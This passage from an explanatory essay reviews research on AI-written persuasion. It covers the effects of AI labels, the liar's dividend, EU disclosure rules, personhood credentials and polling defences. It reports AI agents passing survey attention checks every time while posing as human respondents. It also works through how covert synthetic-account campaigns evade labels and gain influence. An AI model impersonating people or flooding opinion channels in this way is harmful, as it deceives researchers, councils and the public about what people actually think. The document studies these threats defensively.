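Telling readers that AI wrote a message has little effect on how much it persuades them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four little-known policies. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some nothing about the author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Messages with the AI label raised it by 0.11 points more than unlabelled ones, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way, so a label probably reduces a message's effect by less than a fifth.

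Nearly everyone in the AI-label group believed the label, so disbelief cannot explain the result. In the group without a label, 39% thought a person had written the message and 31% thought AI had, so suspicion is common when a researcher asks. Older participants did respond less to the AI label than to the human one. Gallegos and colleagues chose topics on which few people have firm views, and the messages relied on evidence and logic, which a reader can assess without trusting the author. A label might matter more for a comment that claims personal experience.

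A British experiment with a better sample also found that labels affect trust more than opinion. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) asked a random sample of 3,861 adults to read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC news page. A note saying that ChatGPT had produced the article lowered its perceived accuracy by 4% of the scale and readers' interest in the policy by 3%. The note did not change support for the policy or concern about online misinformation. The drop in perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, which suggests that unfamiliarity caused part of it. The label's effect on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between one-sided and two-sided articles.

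People sometimes listen to AI more willingly than to a person. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes research at Stanford in which Robb Willer's team found that AI-written messages on policies such as gun control persuaded about as well as human ones when readers did not know the source. The effects were strongest among people who already supported the policy. Averaging models predict the opposite, and in the chatbot experiments described earlier, agreement had little effect.

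Zakary Tormala, Louise Lu and Adam Duhachek gave people arguments against their own views and varied only the stated author. Participants were more open to the arguments, and more willing to share them, when they thought AI had written them. In one experiment they also felt less animosity towards the other side. They saw AI as well informed, less biased and not trying to persuade them. A campaign's AI accounts would lose this advantage once readers learned that an operator had told the accounts what to argue.

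People view a discussion less favourably when AI runs it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) told 1,850 Germans about discussion tasks such as moderating or summarising arguments, and randomly attributed each task to a person or to AI. Attributing tasks to AI lowered people's willingness to take part by about 0.15 standard deviations and their rating of the discussion's quality by about 0.22. The researchers call this the "AI penalty".

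People who saw large benefits in AI showed no penalty, so AI moderation could drive away one part of the public more than another. The penalty also varied by task, and respondents accepted AI fact-checking about as readily as human fact-checking. The respondents were judging descriptions of a process they had never tried. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point to an earlier study in which people who had experienced AI mediation were more satisfied with it than with human mediation.

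### Trust in strangers

Suspicion lowers trust most when readers know that some speakers are AI but not which ones. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Jakesch and co-workers showed people the same human-written Airbnb profiles, attributed either to AI or to the hosts. Attributing profiles to AI lowered trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles, a result the researchers named the Replicant Effect.

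The same review describes an "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some items make the items without warnings seem more credible. Explaining the labelling policy to participants does not remove the effect. Elmas cites a similar result for AI labels, which made the labelled posts seem less authentic and nearby posts seem more so.

These results suggest that when a reader withdraws weight from a suspected speaker, some of it goes to speakers who are not under suspicion. The averaging rules do not specify where it goes. Suppose a reader gives ten commenters a weight of 0.02 each, and six of them are synthetic. The platform labels four of the six, and the reader halves their weight and divides the rest equally among the other six commenters. Total synthetic weight falls from 0.12 to about 0.09, but the two synthetic commenters who escaped detection each gain a third, rising to about 0.027.

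Real people lose others' trust as well. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI writing tool for people who give emotional support online, participants expected doubt to spread from AI-assisted replies to all replies. One worried about never knowing whether a reply came from a person or a bot. Nobody measured this effect in a working community, but there are signs of it elsewhere. *RealityTest* (2026) collected Reddit examples of people questioning who is real, including a thread about call-centre workers who are tired of customers mistaking them for AI.

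PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports that a team led by Fabian Dvorak at the University of Konstanz found that players showed less trust in classic economic games when they knew that an AI might be making choices that affected their earnings.

### Trust in institutions and the liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for what people gain by dismissing true evidence as fake. This tactic can work on the rational reader. Someone who convinces readers that nine-tenths of their critics are bots cuts each critic's multiplier from 1.5 to 1.04 without posting any fake comments. Thirty net critics would then justify odds of only about 3 to 1.

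*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) used five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans to test whether politicians gain support by calling true stories fake. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians and then read invented responses in which the politician called the story fake. These false claims raised support for the politician more than silence or an apology did. They worked against written reports but largely failed against video, and a fact-check could remove the gain.

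Schiff and colleagues expected the claims to work mainly by making people doubt the scandal, but belief in it did not consistently fall. Some responses that blamed political opponents, giving supporters a reason to rally, also worked. The liar's dividend may therefore depend on loyalty as much as on uncertainty. The tactic succeeded with text, and comments are text, but a politician denying a scandal differs from one claiming that hostile commenters do not exist. People may also doubt video more readily now, because AI video has improved greatly since these experiments.

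*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines a case from Sudan in which a man named Ardol tweeted that an authentic recording was AI-generated. Most of the people who replied rejected the claim because they thought AI could not produce the insider jokes and local jargon in the recording. That was a good reason at the time, but it becomes weaker as AI improves.

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) argues that in international criminal trials, a false claim that evidence was fabricated can have procedural value even if it doesn't persuade the judges. A commander whose recorded order is played in court can say that someone cloned his voice, and the other side then has to respond to the challenge.

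People who doubt particular evidence do not necessarily come to distrust institutions. In experiments by Schiff and colleagues, false claims did not generally reduce trust in the media. General trust in news is low, at 37% across 48 markets, according to Africa Eco News' *Global trust in news falls to lowest level since 2015* (2026), which summarises the Reuters Institute's survey of almost 100,000 people. Politics, economic trouble and changing news habits may all have contributed to the fall, so the survey cannot show how much of it AI caused.

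People can also trust an institution less but use it more. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* to show some of its readers how hard AI-generated images are to recognise. Trust in news, including trust in the newspaper, fell by 0.1 standard deviations. Yet daily visits to its digital content rose by 2.5% immediately afterwards, and after five months the newspaper had lost about a third fewer subscribers from this group. The researchers attribute this to a relatively trustworthy source becoming more valuable when everything else looks doubtful. In an averaging model, weight would move from strangers to institutions, even while people trust both less.

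### Labels and the EU rule

Labels are meant to let influence weights depend on who is speaking. Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required providers of certain AI systems to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to mark synthetic output in machine-readable form (Kovalchuk, 2026, *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*). Those who use such systems have to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The duty to disclose deepfakes has an exception for evidently artistic or satirical content (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

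Operators of covert campaigns have every reason not to comply, and those who run a model on their own machines can leave the marks out. Partial labelling would still help a careful reader. If 90 of 100 voices are synthetic and 81 of those are labelled, the reader can ignore the 81, leaving ten people and nine unlabelled synthetic voices. The multiplier for each remaining voice then rises from 1.04 to 1.24. Because of the implied truth effect, however, readers may treat all 19 as people and use the multiplier for a person, 1.5.

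Labels that identify AI as a post's source may also mislead readers about its accuracy. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* describes an experiment in which Teng Lin and Yiqing Zhang showed 433 people posts about food safety and disease. The labels lowered trust in the true posts and raised it in the false ones.

Labels could reduce a campaign's reach even if they don't change readers' opinions. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports that disclosing AI use can lower a post's engagement. Platforms that rank by predicted engagement would then show labelled posts to fewer people, so feeds could contain a smaller share of AI-generated posts.

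Labeling AI-generated text can also harm people who have their own opinions but need help expressing them. A resident who uses AI to translate a comment from Polish, or who has dyslexia and uses AI to tidy the text, might receive the same label as a bot. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust whether or not people had already suspected it. Most writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues preferred the AI's version of their text, so a label on all AI-assisted text could soon cover most comments and distinguish very little. A label that separated accounts with no person behind them from people who had help would be more informative, but software cannot tell them apart from the text alone.

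### One person, one account

If each account were verified as belonging to a different person, readers could again assume that different voices are separate sources. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes ways to show that an account holder is human and unique without revealing who they are. Some blockchain projects already attempt this. Idena gives users a test meant to be hard for machines, Humanode scans faces, and BrightID relies on people's social connections. In a typical design, an issuer checks each person once and gives them a digital credential. A website can then confirm, without learning the holder's name, that the credential is valid and has not been used there before.

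In the earlier example of a network with 10,000 residents, an operator with 20 popular accounts had 14% of the long-run influence. With one account, the operator would have 0.7%. Credentials would also make commenting expensive again for operators, but not for ordinary users. If an operator had to pay people $20 each to use their credentials, and the platform blocked each credential after 50 comments, a million comments would cost $400,000 in credentials, as much as paying people to type the comments.

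A credential does not show who wrote the words, because its holder can post AI text all day, and a campaign can have each of its many real supporters do the same. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes that a person vouch for every client (a program that connects to a website), which makes that person responsible for the client while still allowing automation.

The main risk is to anonymity. Even if websites learn nothing about who their users are, the issuer knows who holds a credential, and a careless or hostile issuer could link people to what they post. Critics of a government, or people hiding from a violent partner, might stay silent rather than take that risk. People who lack identity documents or refuse to have their face scanned could be unable to comment. Fear of attack already keeps some minority opinions off Reddit, and a system that people merely suspect of identifying them could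 make those opinions even rarer.

### Random-sample polls instead of comment counts

A council can use a random-sample poll, rather than a count of comments, to estimate how many residents support the car ban. Researchers choose the respondents, so an operator cannot add responses by creating accounts. The panel that Wang and colleagues used starts from a national list of postal addresses, and everyone in its target population has a known chance of selection. With 1,000 respondents, such a poll is accurate to within about three percentage points, before allowing for people who decline to answer. It also includes residents who stay quiet, perhaps because they think they are outnumbered.

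Polls that let anyone join are much easier to corrupt. If 100 of 1,000 respondents are AI agents that all oppose the ban, measured support falls from 70% to 63%. The usual defence is the attention check, a question that only a careful reader answers correctly. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (Panda, Chona and colleagues, 2026), agents based on three small, freely available models filled in a test survey 600 times and passed the checks in its text and image pages every time.

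*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that agents operating a web browser often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people. However, an operator can look for a model that does not refuse. The paper's recommendations include asking participants directly about AI use, adding open-ended attention checks and tracking keystrokes, though keystroke tracking may also flag people who dictate their answers or paste in a translation. Many of the persuasion experiments recruited participants from paid-study websites, so researchers who repeat them face the same screening problem.

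Random selection limits the damage but does not remove it, because a selected resident can have an AI fill in the questionnaire. If a tenth of respondents did so and the AI's answers split evenly between support and opposition, measured support would fall from 70% to 68%. Surveying people in person or by post would reduce the damage further but would cost more per answer.

A poll also cannot fully replace what comments used to provide. It records opinions that synthetic voices may already have changed, and it usually gives little information about how much people care or why. A council could use a poll to measure support and read the comments only for their arguments, checking each argument once no matter how many accounts repeat it.
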